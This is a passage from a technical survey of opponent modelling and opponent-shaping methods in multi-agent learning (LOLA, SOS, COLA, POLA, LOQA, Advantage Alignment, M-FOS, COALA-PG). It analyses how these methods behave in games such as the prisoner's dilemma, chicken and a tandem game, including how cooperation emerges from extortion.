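The guarantee depends on a special property of these games, which is that their equilibria are interchangeable (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014, *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*). If the agent follows its half of one equilibrium and the opponent follows its half of another, the two halves still form an equilibrium, so the agent doesn't need to know which one its opponent is following.

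Acting on a correct opponent model can be worse than ignoring it. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) studies opponents who make mistakes at random but make worse ones less often. How bad a mistake is depends on the agent's own policy, so changing the policy changes the opponent's behaviour. As a result, an agent can best-respond to the opponent's current mistakes and still earn less than it would by playing the equilibrium. To avoid this, it has to account for the opponent's reaction when choosing its policy, which is computationally hard in games with many moves. In the paper's experiments, however, simple best-responding usually beat equilibrium play.

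With three players, an equilibrium policy may offer no protection. Consider a game in which each player shows heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If everyone chooses at random, the policies form an equilibrium and each player breaks even on average. No single opponent can hurt the agent by changing policy. But if both opponents always show tails, even without agreeing to, an agent that still chooses at random is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 a round.

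Two players whose interests partly coincide can also follow different equilibria, as in chicken. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses a version in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. In one equilibrium the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and in another they do the reverse. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favours them, both go straight and crash.

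An agent can still protect itself by preparing for the worst case, as if the other player wanted only to hurt it. In chicken this means always swerving, which guarantees at least −1. As with constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent loses a lot when the other player would have cooperated. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini let the agent decide how much of this protection to give up, based on its confidence in its prediction and the risk it will accept.

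In Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, the agent assumes that the other player tries to hurt it with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response in its own interest. The agent best-responds to this combination. One exists in every finite game for any ε, though finding it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. In the game of chicken, the agent can swerve 90% of the time, as in the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, as long as ε is at most 10%. Above that, it should always swerve. In a second example, a guard chooses which of three targets to defend. For ε between about 31% and 57%, the guard's safe policy differs from both the Nash equilibrium and the worst-case policy.

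Ganzfried suggests that an agent with an opponent model could substitute the model for the hostile player, which would extend the restricted Nash response to games with shared interests or several players. But neither version limits the agent's losses, whereas a restricted response does in a two-player zero-sum game. In chicken, an agent that sets ε at 5% can still go straight one time in ten. Against a driver who never swerves, it would average −1.9, while always swerving would have guaranteed at least −1.

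## Predicting the co-player's next learning step

The methods so far estimate the co-player's policy and then respond to it. If the co-player is learning, the agent's behaviour also affects what the co-player learns, and therefore how it plays later. A learning-aware agent tries to predict the co-player's next update and influence that update in its own favour. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Opponent shaping requires a model of the co-player's learning rule, and that model can be wrong even when the agent knows the co-player's current policy exactly.

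### Deriving LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method on which most later work builds, known as LOLA. Suppose that each player's policy depends on a single adjustable number, or parameter, θ₁ for the agent and θ₂ for the co-player. It might set the probability of cooperating, for example. Let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs, which depend on both parameters. LOLA assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, which improves its own payoff step by step and treats everyone else as fixed. Its next step is

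Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

The derivative measures how fast the co-player's payoff rises as θ₂ rises, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The agent doesn't maximise its payoff against the current θ₂ but its payoff after this imagined step. For a small step, that is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂

To decide which way to move θ₁, the agent differentiates this expression with respect to θ₁. The co-player's step depends on θ₁ too, because V₂ does, so the result has three terms:

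| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | ∂V₁/∂θ₁ | the direct effect of θ₁ on the agent's payoff |
| Anticipation | Δθ₂ × ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ | how that effect will differ once the co-player has moved |
| Shaping | η × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ | how θ₁ alters the co-player's step, times what the alteration is worth to the agent |

An agent that only anticipates takes the co-player's next learning step as given and prepares for it, while an agent that shapes also considers how its own change would alter that step.

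Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipation term to concentrate on shaping. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) kept both terms and also tested LookAhead, which anticipates but does not shape. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LookAhead agents mostly defected, while LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. Cooperation therefore came from the shaping term. If an agent becomes more likely to reward cooperation and punish defection, a naive co-player gains more by cooperating, so its next learning step is towards cooperation. The agent benefits from that step, so it has a reason to reciprocate.

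### LOLA's results in repeated games

Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of identical learners in two infinitely repeated games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. A policy consisted of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the exact version, the learners calculated all the derivatives from both policies. In the sampled version, they estimated them from simulated play. The figures are from the end of 50 training runs:

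| Learners | Prisoner's dilemma: play consistent with tit-for-tat | Prisoner's dilemma: payoff per round | Matching pennies: play at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0% |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% |

In matching pennies, naive learners adopted nearly deterministic policies, which are easy to exploit, so their payoffs swung widely. Foerster and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that a LOLA agent predicts that any departure from 50–50 will make it more exploitable after the opponent's next learning step.

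LOLA also competed in a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms. It had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies, where players cannot gain by cooperating.

To see whether more sophisticated models of learning would pay, they added a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its co-player is an ordinary LOLA agent. The table gives each learner's payoff per round in the prisoner's dilemma:

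| Learner | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

The second-order agent has the wrong model of a naive learner and earns 0.18 less than LOLA when playing against one. Its model of a LOLA agent is correct, but it still earns 0.13 less against one than a LOLA agent that wrongly models its co-player as a naive learner. All these methods make small local improvements rather than computing full best responses, so a more accurate model does not necessarily bring a higher payoff.

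### Two LOLA agents on a tandem

A game devised by Letcher and colleagues shows how the mistake can hurt both sides. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. The tandem moves smoothly only if the forces roughly cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to make as small as possible, are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

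The slope of a naive learner's loss with respect to its own force is 2(x + y) − 2, so two naive learners stop adjusting when x + y = 1. If they start with equal forces, each finishes at 0.5 with a loss of 0. Each would have a lower loss, −0.25, if their forces were equal and summed to 0.5.

Now suppose both riders use the original LOLA rule with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, which is the learning rate that each attributes to the other. Rider 1 expects rider 2's next step to be −0.1 × (2(x + y) − 2). An extra unit of x therefore seems to lower rider 2's next step by 0.2. Each unit less of y is worth 2(x + y) to rider 1, so the slope that rider 1 acts on is

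2(x + y) − 2 − 0.2 × 2(x + y)

This is zero when x + y = 1.25. With equal forces, each rider's loss is 1.25² − 1.25 = 0.3125. At that point, extra force directly raises a rider's loss by 0.5 per unit, but neither rider yields because each expects the other to yield and offset the increase.

The exact figures depend on which terms the learners include:

| Learning rule of both riders | x + y at rest | Loss each |
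|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 0 |
| LookAhead (anticipation only) | 1 | 0 |
| Original LOLA (shaping only) | 1.25 | 0.3125 |
| LOLA with both terms | 1.333 | 0.444 |
| LOLA with both terms and no small-step approximation | 1.3125 | 0.410 |

The riders could notice this error. At x + y = 1.25, each predicts that the other will reduce its force by 0.05 at the next step, but the other's force doesn't change. An agent that compared predicted updates with real ones would see the same discrepancy every time, but LOLA doesn't make this comparison.

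The same rule works very well for an agent using it against a learner that is actually naive. If both riders learn at the same speed, x + y settles at about 1.11. The LOLA rider then keeps pushing harder while the naive rider keeps giving way, so LOLA's loss falls without limit and the naive rider's grows. The harm in the symmetrical case arises because both agents attempt this on each other.

### SOS: shaping without losing stability

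Letcher and colleagues call LOLA's behaviour on the tandem "arrogant". Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. SOS chooses p so that the agent's step never points against the one LookAhead would take, and shrinks p towards zero near points where naive learners would stop.

Letcher and colleagues prove that, with small enough learning rates, SOS can settle only where naive learners would also stop. It converges to any of these points that is stable if it starts close enough. In 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS learners reached an average loss of 0, compared with 4/9 for LOLA with both terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA learners did.

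SOS still models the co-player as a naive learner with known payoffs, and it can be exploited. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) paired SOS and LOLA on the tandem game. Two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. Whoever deploys the agents therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma, because LOLA does better whichever method the other side uses, even though both sides would prefer that everyone used SOS. Letcher and colleagues' version of SOS also uses the same p for all learners, which assumes some coordination between them, whereas Hutter let each learner calculate its own p.

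The restriction can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. In Hutter's version of the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 in its own favour. The responder always accepts the fair split but may reject the unfair one, which leaves both players with nothing. A LOLA responder with a high enough look-ahead rate sometimes becomes less willing to accept 8–2, because this pushes the proposer towards 5–5. An SOS responder never does, because accepting $2 is better than nothing in the short run, so the LookAhead step is always towards accepting, and SOS cannot go against that step.

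### COLA: learners with consistent models

SOS limits the damage from LOLA's wrong model but does not correct it. An alternative is for each agent to predict correctly that the other is also shaping. An agent could assume that its co-player uses LOLA, then at the next level that its co-player assumes a LOLA co-player, and so on, much as in level-k reasoning. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) show in *COLA* that this sequence need not converge. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the predicted steps roughly double with each level.

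COLA looks directly for a pair of update rules, f₁ and f₂, instead of working through the levels one at a time. Each rule must give the step a shaping agent would take if it knew its co-player followed the other rule. Two neural networks represent the rules, and training reduces the mismatch between the step each rule gives and the step it should give.

Willi and colleagues prove that making LOLA's model consistent does not fix its failure on the tandem, which researchers had suspected came from the inconsistency. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, their equations can be solved by hand. Repeatedly raising the level of reasoning leads to a consistent pair of rules that settles at x + y ≈ 1.17. Each rider then has a loss of 0.2, compared with 0.41 under LOLA. Correcting the model of the co-player's learning rule therefore removes about half of the loss. It also removes the prediction error that could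 have signalled a problem, since each rider now correctly predicts that the other will stay put.

The remaining loss may come from a mistaken assumption about timing. Letcher and colleagues point out that LOLA treats the co-player's step as a reaction to the agent's new parameter, although the co-player cannot see that parameter until the following step. COLA's equations contain the same assumption. LookAhead omits it, but LookAhead agents don't learn to cooperate. A co-player does react eventually, and a method that looks only one step ahead can account for that reaction only by treating it as if it happened sooner.

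Consistency did help in other ways. COLA converged over a wider range of look-ahead rates than LOLA, and at high rates it was the only method tested that reliably reached the fair split in the ultimatum game. In the prisoner's dilemma, its payoffs were close to the best possible at a look-ahead rate of 1. At 0.03 it learned to defect, as did the other methods. COLA's networks satisfied the consistency equations less well in the prisoner's dilemma than in simpler games. COLA requires the co-player's payoff function, parameters and derivatives, and Willi and colleagues tested it only on small two-player games.

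### POLA: the same policy in different parameters

LOLA's prediction also depends on how a program represents a policy, even though the representation itself has no effect on play. Suppose that in the tandem game each rider's program stores its force in different units, so that x = 2w and y = 2z, and the learners adjust w and z. The slope with respect to z is twice the slope with respect to y, and each unit of z changes y by two, so a predicted learning step is four times as large when measured in real force. With a nominal look-ahead rate of 0.1, two learners using the original LOLA rule now settle at x + y = 5, with a loss of 20 each instead of 0.3125, although the game and the available forces are unchanged.

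Zhao, Grosse and colleagues found this problem in the prisoner's dilemma in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). When they parameterized a policy's five probabilities differently, LOLA completely failed to find tit-for-tat, even though the learners could still represent exactly the same policies. LOLA also often failed when a neural network represented the policy.

The POLA method measures the size of an update by how much it changes behaviour. The agent chooses a new policy that raises its payoff, with a penalty for moving far from its old action probabilities, and assumes that its co-player will do the same. In the ideal form of POLA, the resulting policy doesn't depend on how either player's policy is parameterised. An exact solution usually takes too much computation, so practical versions approximate it with a series of small steps and are only roughly independent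 of the parameterisation.

Zhao and colleagues varied how much players gained by cooperating. POLA found tit-for-tat with both a simple table of probabilities and a neural network, but LOLA with a network failed to find it when the gains were smaller. In ten runs of a harder version, where policies could depend on the whole history of play, POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and defected against a program that always defected. LOLA agents often learned to defect against everyone.

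POLA needs many simulated games for each update. Its model of the co-player can still be wrong, because each agent assumes that the other makes a cautious update to improve its own payoff, ignoring that the other is shaping too. COLA addresses this inconsistency but, unlike POLA, remains sensitive to the choice of parameters.

### LOQA: a co-player that follows its action values

LOLA and POLA have to simulate the co-player's learning steps and differentiate through them, which is slow and uses a lot of memory. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, replace those steps with a simpler assumption. Let Q₂(s, b) be the total future payoff that the co-player can expect after taking action b in situation s. LOQA assumes that the co-player chooses b with probability

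exp(Q₂(s, b)) / (sum of exp(Q₂(s, b′)) over all available actions b′)

If cooperating is worth 3 to the co-player and defecting is worth 2, the co-player cooperates 73% of the time. If the agent starts to punish defection, lowering the value of defecting to 1, the co-player cooperates 88% of the time. LOQA estimates from ordinary games how the agent's behaviour changes the co-player's action values, then uses the formula to predict how the co-player's actions will change.

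The main test was the Coin Game, a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players collect red and blue coins, one colour belonging to each. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other player, that player loses 2 points. On a 3-by-3 grid, LOQA agents averaged about 0.30 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. They lost only 0.05 points per step against an agent that always defects. Training took two hours, compared with eight for POLA.

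The difference grew on larger grids, where retaliating for a stolen coin takes several moves. All three LOQA runs met a demanding standard for cooperation and resistance to exploitation on grids up to 6 by 6, and two did so on a 7-by-7 grid. No run of POLA, or of another method that assumes no particular learning rule, met that standard on any grid larger than 3 by 3.

LOQA, however, relies on a stronger assumption about the co-player's behaviour. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that it can't shape a co-player that doesn't choose actions by their values. A co-player may also respond to differences in value much less sharply than the formula predicts. If it gave them only a tenth of the weight, the punishment in the example would raise its cooperation from 52% to 55%, not from 73% to 88%. The agent would still take most of the loss from retaliating, but the co-player's behaviour would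 change little.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a small change in an ordinary learning rule. They keep LOQA's assumption that the co-player favours actions with higher values, with an adjustable sensitivity β, and state explicitly that it learns to maximise its own payoff. Their method uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the player's average expectation in that situation. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time t, A₁(t), with

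A₁(t) + β × γ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × A₂(t)

where A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage and γ is the discount factor. Suppose β × γ is 0.5, and an action would cost the agent 0.5 but benefit the co-player by 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = +0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If they add up to −2, the total is −1.5, and it becomes less likely to. The agent thus rewards a co-player after a history that went well for it and punishes one after a history that went badly, as tit-for-tat does.

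Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has this form up to a scaling factor, and that LOLA's term has a similar form if the policies are parametrised in a particular way. They also prove that the added term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so it does not push players away from one. This avoids LOLA's trouble in the tandem game, but it also means the term does not push players out of bad equilibria such as permanent mutual defection. In experiments, the agents learned a policy resembling tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and performed about as well as LOQA in the Coin Game. Unlike LOQA, the method also works with continuous actions, such as how much money to invest.

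*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies it to InvestESG, a simulated economy. Five companies decide how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change, and three investors decide which companies to fund. Spending by one company lowers the risk of heatwaves, heavy rain and drought for all five over a simulated century.

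With the default settings, making investors care more about the climate hardly changed the outcome, which suggested no real conflict between private and collective interests. Duque and colleagues created one by making each dollar of climate spending 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than a standard learning algorithm did, even when the standard algorithm's investors were rewarded for backing greener companies. It reached the same final climate risk with less climate spending, mainly by spending when risk was rising and sharing the cost between companies.

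Advantage Alignment also scaled better than training every agent to maximise the group's total reward. That approach failed to find the best policies with more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment gave consistent results with up to ten agents. Duque and colleagues suggest that errors in the agents' own value estimates helped. While a policy is improving, those estimates lag behind, so recent results exceed them. The sum of past advantages is then positive, and the agents treat one another as if their history had been good. This effect favours cooperation early in training and fades as the estimates catch up.

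Within each group, the companies or investors shared one set of parameters during training. Each agent's assumptions about the others were therefore much more accurate than they would be in a real market. The experiments do not test what happens when a firm's competitors learn by a different rule.

### A wrong learning rate

All the methods that simulate a learning step need a value for its size. In the tandem game with the original LOLA rule, each rider's loss after settling is 2η/(1 − 2η)², where η is the learning rate that each attributes to the other. The loss is 0.02 at a rate of 0.01, 0.31 at 0.1 and 1.11 at 0.2, and from 0.5 upwards the riders never settle. Their actual learning rate affects how quickly they settle but not where.

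A co-player that has stopped learning has a learning rate of zero. If a LOLA agent assumes a rate of 0.1 against a rider with a fixed force, it pushes until x + y = 1.25, although its best response is to stop at x + y = 1. This error raises its loss by 0.25² = 0.0625. Two LOLA agents lose much more against each other because both push too hard.

Overestimating the co-player's learning rate can also help. Hutter studied a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which agents can predict how their co-player will act towards them, so each can make its cooperation depend on the other's. The agents updated their policies 1,000 times. When LOLA agents assumed a rate far below the true one, they behaved like naive learners and defected. Cooperation was almost certain when they assumed about three times the true rate, but became less reliable at much higher assumed rates. Assuming a higher rate is roughly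 equivalent to looking several learning steps ahead, so it can partly make up for LOLA looking only one step ahead.

In chicken, the same overestimate serves to exploit the other player. Both drivers get 30 if they swerve and −30 if they go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. Hutter gave every learner a true rate of 1 and varied the rate it attributed to its co-player. These are the average final payoffs to the agent in each row over 100 runs:

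| Agent's assumed rate | Co-player assumes 1 | Co-player assumes 3 | Co-player assumes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 |

An agent that assumes a rate of 3 beats one that assumes the correct rate, 33.0 to 9.8. But an agent that assumes a rate of 10 almost always ends up giving way to either of them. So there is no safe direction in which to err, and the best rate to assume depends on what the other agent's designer has chosen.

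Those agents calculated the exact payoff after the imagined step. With the small-step approximation and a large assumed rate, both LOLA and SOS agents ended up going straight and crashing. Each expected its co-player to swerve, which would make going straight the right choice. SOS did not prevent this because it only keeps the agent's step in line with LookAhead's, and LookAhead made the same wrong prediction. A naive learner would have started to swerve.

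### A wrong objective

To predict which way a co-player will move, the agent must also know what the co-player is trying to achieve. Suppose rider 2 is a naive learner that simply wants to match rider 1's force, so its real loss is (x − y)². If rider 1 pushes harder, rider 2 now pushes harder too. The outcome depends on what rider 1 assumes:

| Rider 1's model | x + y at rest | Rider 1's loss |
|---|---|---|
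| Original LOLA, with the tandem loss for rider 2 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| No model of learning | 1 | 0 |
| Original LOLA, with rider 2's real loss | 0.83 | −0.14 |

Shaping rider 2's learning works better than ignoring it when rider 1 assumes the right objective for rider 2, but worse when it assumes the wrong one, because rider 1 then predicts a reaction in the wrong direction. Rider 1 could detect the error by changing its force slightly and watching which way rider 2 moves. Checking whether rider 2's policy is still changing would not reveal the error, since both riders' policies eventually stop changing.

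### No access to the co-player's parameters

Most of these experiments let an agent read its co-player's parameters directly, which is rarely possible with a rival. An agent can instead fit an opponent model to the co-player's observed actions and differentiate through the model. When Foerster and colleagues did this in the Coin Game, the share of coins LOLA agents picked up that matched their own colour fell from about 80% to about 60%. For agents that ignore colour, the share would be about 50%.

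Very different settings of a neural network can produce the same behaviour, so an agent can never determine its co-player's actual parameters from observed actions alone. A LOLA agent's prediction depends on which of these settings it fits, while a POLA agent's prediction depends on this much less. Zhao and colleagues found that POLA agents with fitted models behaved much like those with direct access to the co-player's parameters in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperated only slightly less in the Coin Game. The agents with fitted models still had to know the rules of the game and the co-player's payoffs, which the models did not supply.

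## Influencing learners without assuming their learning rule

LOLA and its successors predict a co-player's next learning step from an assumed learning rule, usually a naive learner's. An agent doesn't need to assume a rule if it can play against learners many times and learn from experience which of its behaviours change theirs in ways that raise its own payoff. It then needs no derivatives of the co-player's payoff, and it can plan for effects that take many learning steps to appear.

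### Learning over whole training runs

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, introduced this approach under the name M-FOS. It places an ordinary game, such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, inside a larger one:

1. An outer agent observes the policies that both players used in the last episode and chooses its own policy for the next.
2. The players play the episode, and the outer agent's payoff in it counts as its reward for that choice.
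3. The co-player updates its policy by whatever rule it uses.
4. After 100 episodes the run ends. The outer agent adjusts its way of choosing policies to earn more over a whole run, and a new run starts with fresh players.

*Leading the Pack* (2023) explains that the co-player learns after every episode, while the shaping agent learns only after the whole series. If a defection earns a little now but makes the co-player uncooperative for the next 50 episodes, the shaping agent's total reward for the series includes both effects.

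Lu and colleagues used the same prisoner's dilemma as in the LOLA experiments, where mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −2. These are average payoffs per round:

| Co-player | M-FOS earns | Co-player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA earned only −1.30 against the naive learner, even though it used the learner's exact learning rule. M-FOS did better because it planned further ahead. It played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated reliably, then alternated between giving small rewards for cooperation and defecting. Because the learner takes small steps, it kept adjusting to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped. The learner's score therefore fell below −2, which it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

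The result against LOLA is less solid. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better score for each pairing. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA only when trained with a genetic algorithm. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, the two ended close to mutual cooperation, with M-FOS scoring −1.03 and LOLA −1.02.

In the game of chicken, LOLA scored 0.87 and M-FOS scored −0.94. After its first update, LOLA usually committed to going straight, so M-FOS had to swerve. When M-FOS could also choose its starting policy, it committed first and scored 0.5, while LOLA scored −1.5.

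"Model-free" here means the agent has no explicit model of how the co-player learns. In these small games, M-FOS still had access to the co-player's current policy. In the Coin Game it saw only past play, and it scored 44.3 to a naive learner's −24.6. M-FOS also has to train against a co-player that learns from scratch thousands of times. No real rival would allow this, so in practice it would train against stand-ins. Choosing the stand-ins means making an assumption about the rival's learning rule, which can be wrong just as an explicit formula for that rule can.

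### Crediting an action with its effect on learning

Learners usually play many copies of a game in parallel and update on the average, because a single game is too noisy. This makes it easy for a shaping agent to undervalue its own influence. For example, suppose an agent plays 16 copies against one learner. By being generous in one copy, the agent loses 1 point there but slightly shifts the learner's next update, and then earns 0.1 points more in every copy. The total gain is 1.6 points, which is more than the agent lost. An agent that compares the loss of 1 point with the average gain of 0.1 points per copy will never be generous.

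Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that M-FOS's reinforcement-learning rule contains this error. Their rule, COALA-PG, corrects it by dividing the payoff from the rest of the current episode by the number of copies before adding the average later payoff. Like M-FOS, COALA-PG doesn't need access to the co-player's parameters or learning rule.

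Meulemans and colleagues' agent is a sequence model, a neural network that reads a history in order. The history spans episodes, so the agent can detect how a co-player's behaviour is changing. They trained such agents on runs of 20 ten-round games, three quarters of the time against naive learners and otherwise against each other, without telling them which they faced. Agents trained with COALA-PG learned to cooperate with each other, while agents trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting. M-FOS agents had cooperated with each other in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, but there the payoffs were calculated exactly, so the rule needed no estimates from parallel games.

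### Extortion

Shaping agents often extort naive learners, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012) had already described mathematically. An extortion policy makes cooperation the learner's best option while keeping the larger share of the gains for the player using it. The policy needs information only from the previous round. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, such a policy can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does.

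Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose the extorter wants its gain over the mutual-defection payoff to be three times its co-player's:

extorter's payoff − 1 = 3 × (co-player's payoff − 1)

One policy that enforces this is:

| Previous round | Extorter cooperates with probability |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 7/26 |
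| Both defected | 0 |

Now let the co-player cooperate with a fixed probability in every round. Over a long game the average payoffs are:

| Co-player cooperates | Extorter earns | Co-player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A learner that adjusts its play to raise its own payoff will move from the top row to the bottom. This almost doubles its payoff, but it still gets much less than the 3 it would get if both players always cooperated. Setting the multiple to 1 instead of 3 gives a fair version of the policy, whose most responsive form is tit-for-tat.

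### How extortion turns into cooperation

Two copies of this extorter eventually defect against each other forever and earn 1 a round, because each cooperates only some of the time and never after mutual defection. If one switched to constant cooperation, it would earn 1.91 a round. Two extorters that keep learning therefore each have a reason to become more cooperative.

Meulemans and colleagues built their explanation of cooperation on this. They used policies with five probabilities, as in the LOLA experiments, and calculated payoffs exactly. The explanation has three steps:

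1. Naive learners can be extorted. A learning-aware agent that started out always defecting learned to reward some of a naive learner's cooperation, because this made the learner cooperate more. The resulting policies closely fitted Press and Dyson's formula.
2. Two extorters push each other towards cooperation. When agents that had learned extortion against naive learners met each other, each found that cooperating more paid better, and both policies became cooperative.
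3. A mixed population supplies both pressures. Naive learners give agents a reason to abandon constant defection, and other learning-aware agents give them a reason to stop extorting.

A population of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. None of them could observe a co-player learning, so they had no evidence from experience that rewarding cooperation would benefit them. In the mixed population, mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium, and agents that started from it moved away from it. Mutual tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster. Agents that started from it still ended up cooperating fully with each other.

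The same account explains why M-FOS cooperated with itself in the prisoner's dilemma, since Lu and colleagues first trained it against naive learners and then gradually replaced them with copies of M-FOS. It also explains why LOLA's behaviour depends on how many steps it looks ahead. LOLA imagines a naive learner that starts from the real co-player's policy. After a few look-ahead steps, the imagined learner still plays much like the real co-player, which is also a shaper. After 20 steps, it has moved so far from that policy that only the incentive to extort remains, so two LOLA agents try to extort each other and earn little reward.

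### Cooperation from adapting within a game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues removed the division between naive learners and shapers. Their agents are small sequence models that can adapt in context, meaning that they adjust their behaviour to the history of an interaction without changing their weights. Such an agent behaves like a naive learner within a game, but training between games changes its weights and can teach it to exploit the other agents' adaptation.

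The game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other loses 1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed player with the same kind of five-probability policy. The agent was not told who its co-player was and had to work it out from the moves.

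Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that treats other agents as part of the environment. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the whole sequence of actions, outcomes and rewards, so the network models both the opponent and the agent itself. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its predicted choice slightly towards the action that yields more reward. After each batch of games, the network trains again on all the data so far.

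With both methods the agents learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs. Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection instead:

- In one version, the agents learned at the start of each game whom they faced. For a fixed player they received its exact probabilities, and for another learning agent they received a marker.
- In the other, the agents trained only against another learning agent. For PPI, this version also removed the fixed players from the games used to pretrain the network.

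The first change is the more surprising because it gave the agents better information. An agent that already knows its co-player's policy does not need to learn how to infer it from play, so it does not learn to adapt during a game. A co-player can then do little to influence its behaviour within the game, and rewarding its cooperation achieves nothing.

To check this explanation, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against the random fixed players. It learned to identify an unfamiliar fixed policy during the game and switch to the best response. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the frozen agent's in-game adaptation to draw it into cooperating on unfair terms. The A2C extorter scored about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation gives, while the PPI extorter scored about 0.9.

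In the next stage, two extorters trained against each other. Each made the other more cooperative during the game, and training then reinforced the change. The PPI agents settled on cooperation. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs later returned to mutual defection.

Full training with the mixed pool combines these pressures. Early in training, two learning agents began games by trying to extort each other, then cooperated more as the game went on. The learning agents mostly defected against fixed players that did not reciprocate as tit-for-tat does.

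### Why accurate adaptation invites extortion

The frozen agent in these experiments inferred its co-player's policy from play and responded well to it, as an opponent-modelling agent should. This made it exploitable, because an extorter can gain only from a player that responds to incentives.

The model-error cost doesn't measure this loss. Against the extorter in the worked example, an agent with a perfect model cooperates in every round and earns 1.91. No policy earns more against that extorter, so the model-error cost is zero. The agent earns less than 3 because the extorter chose its policy knowing that the agent would adapt to it.

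To isolate this effect, Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against a co-player that could see its next policy in advance and calculate a close approximation to the best response. M-FOS still earned −0.71, better than mutual cooperation, with a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion. The ordinary naive learner did worse than extortion alone could explain, because it also responded too slowly. A faster learner or a better opponent model would reduce only the loss from slow responses.

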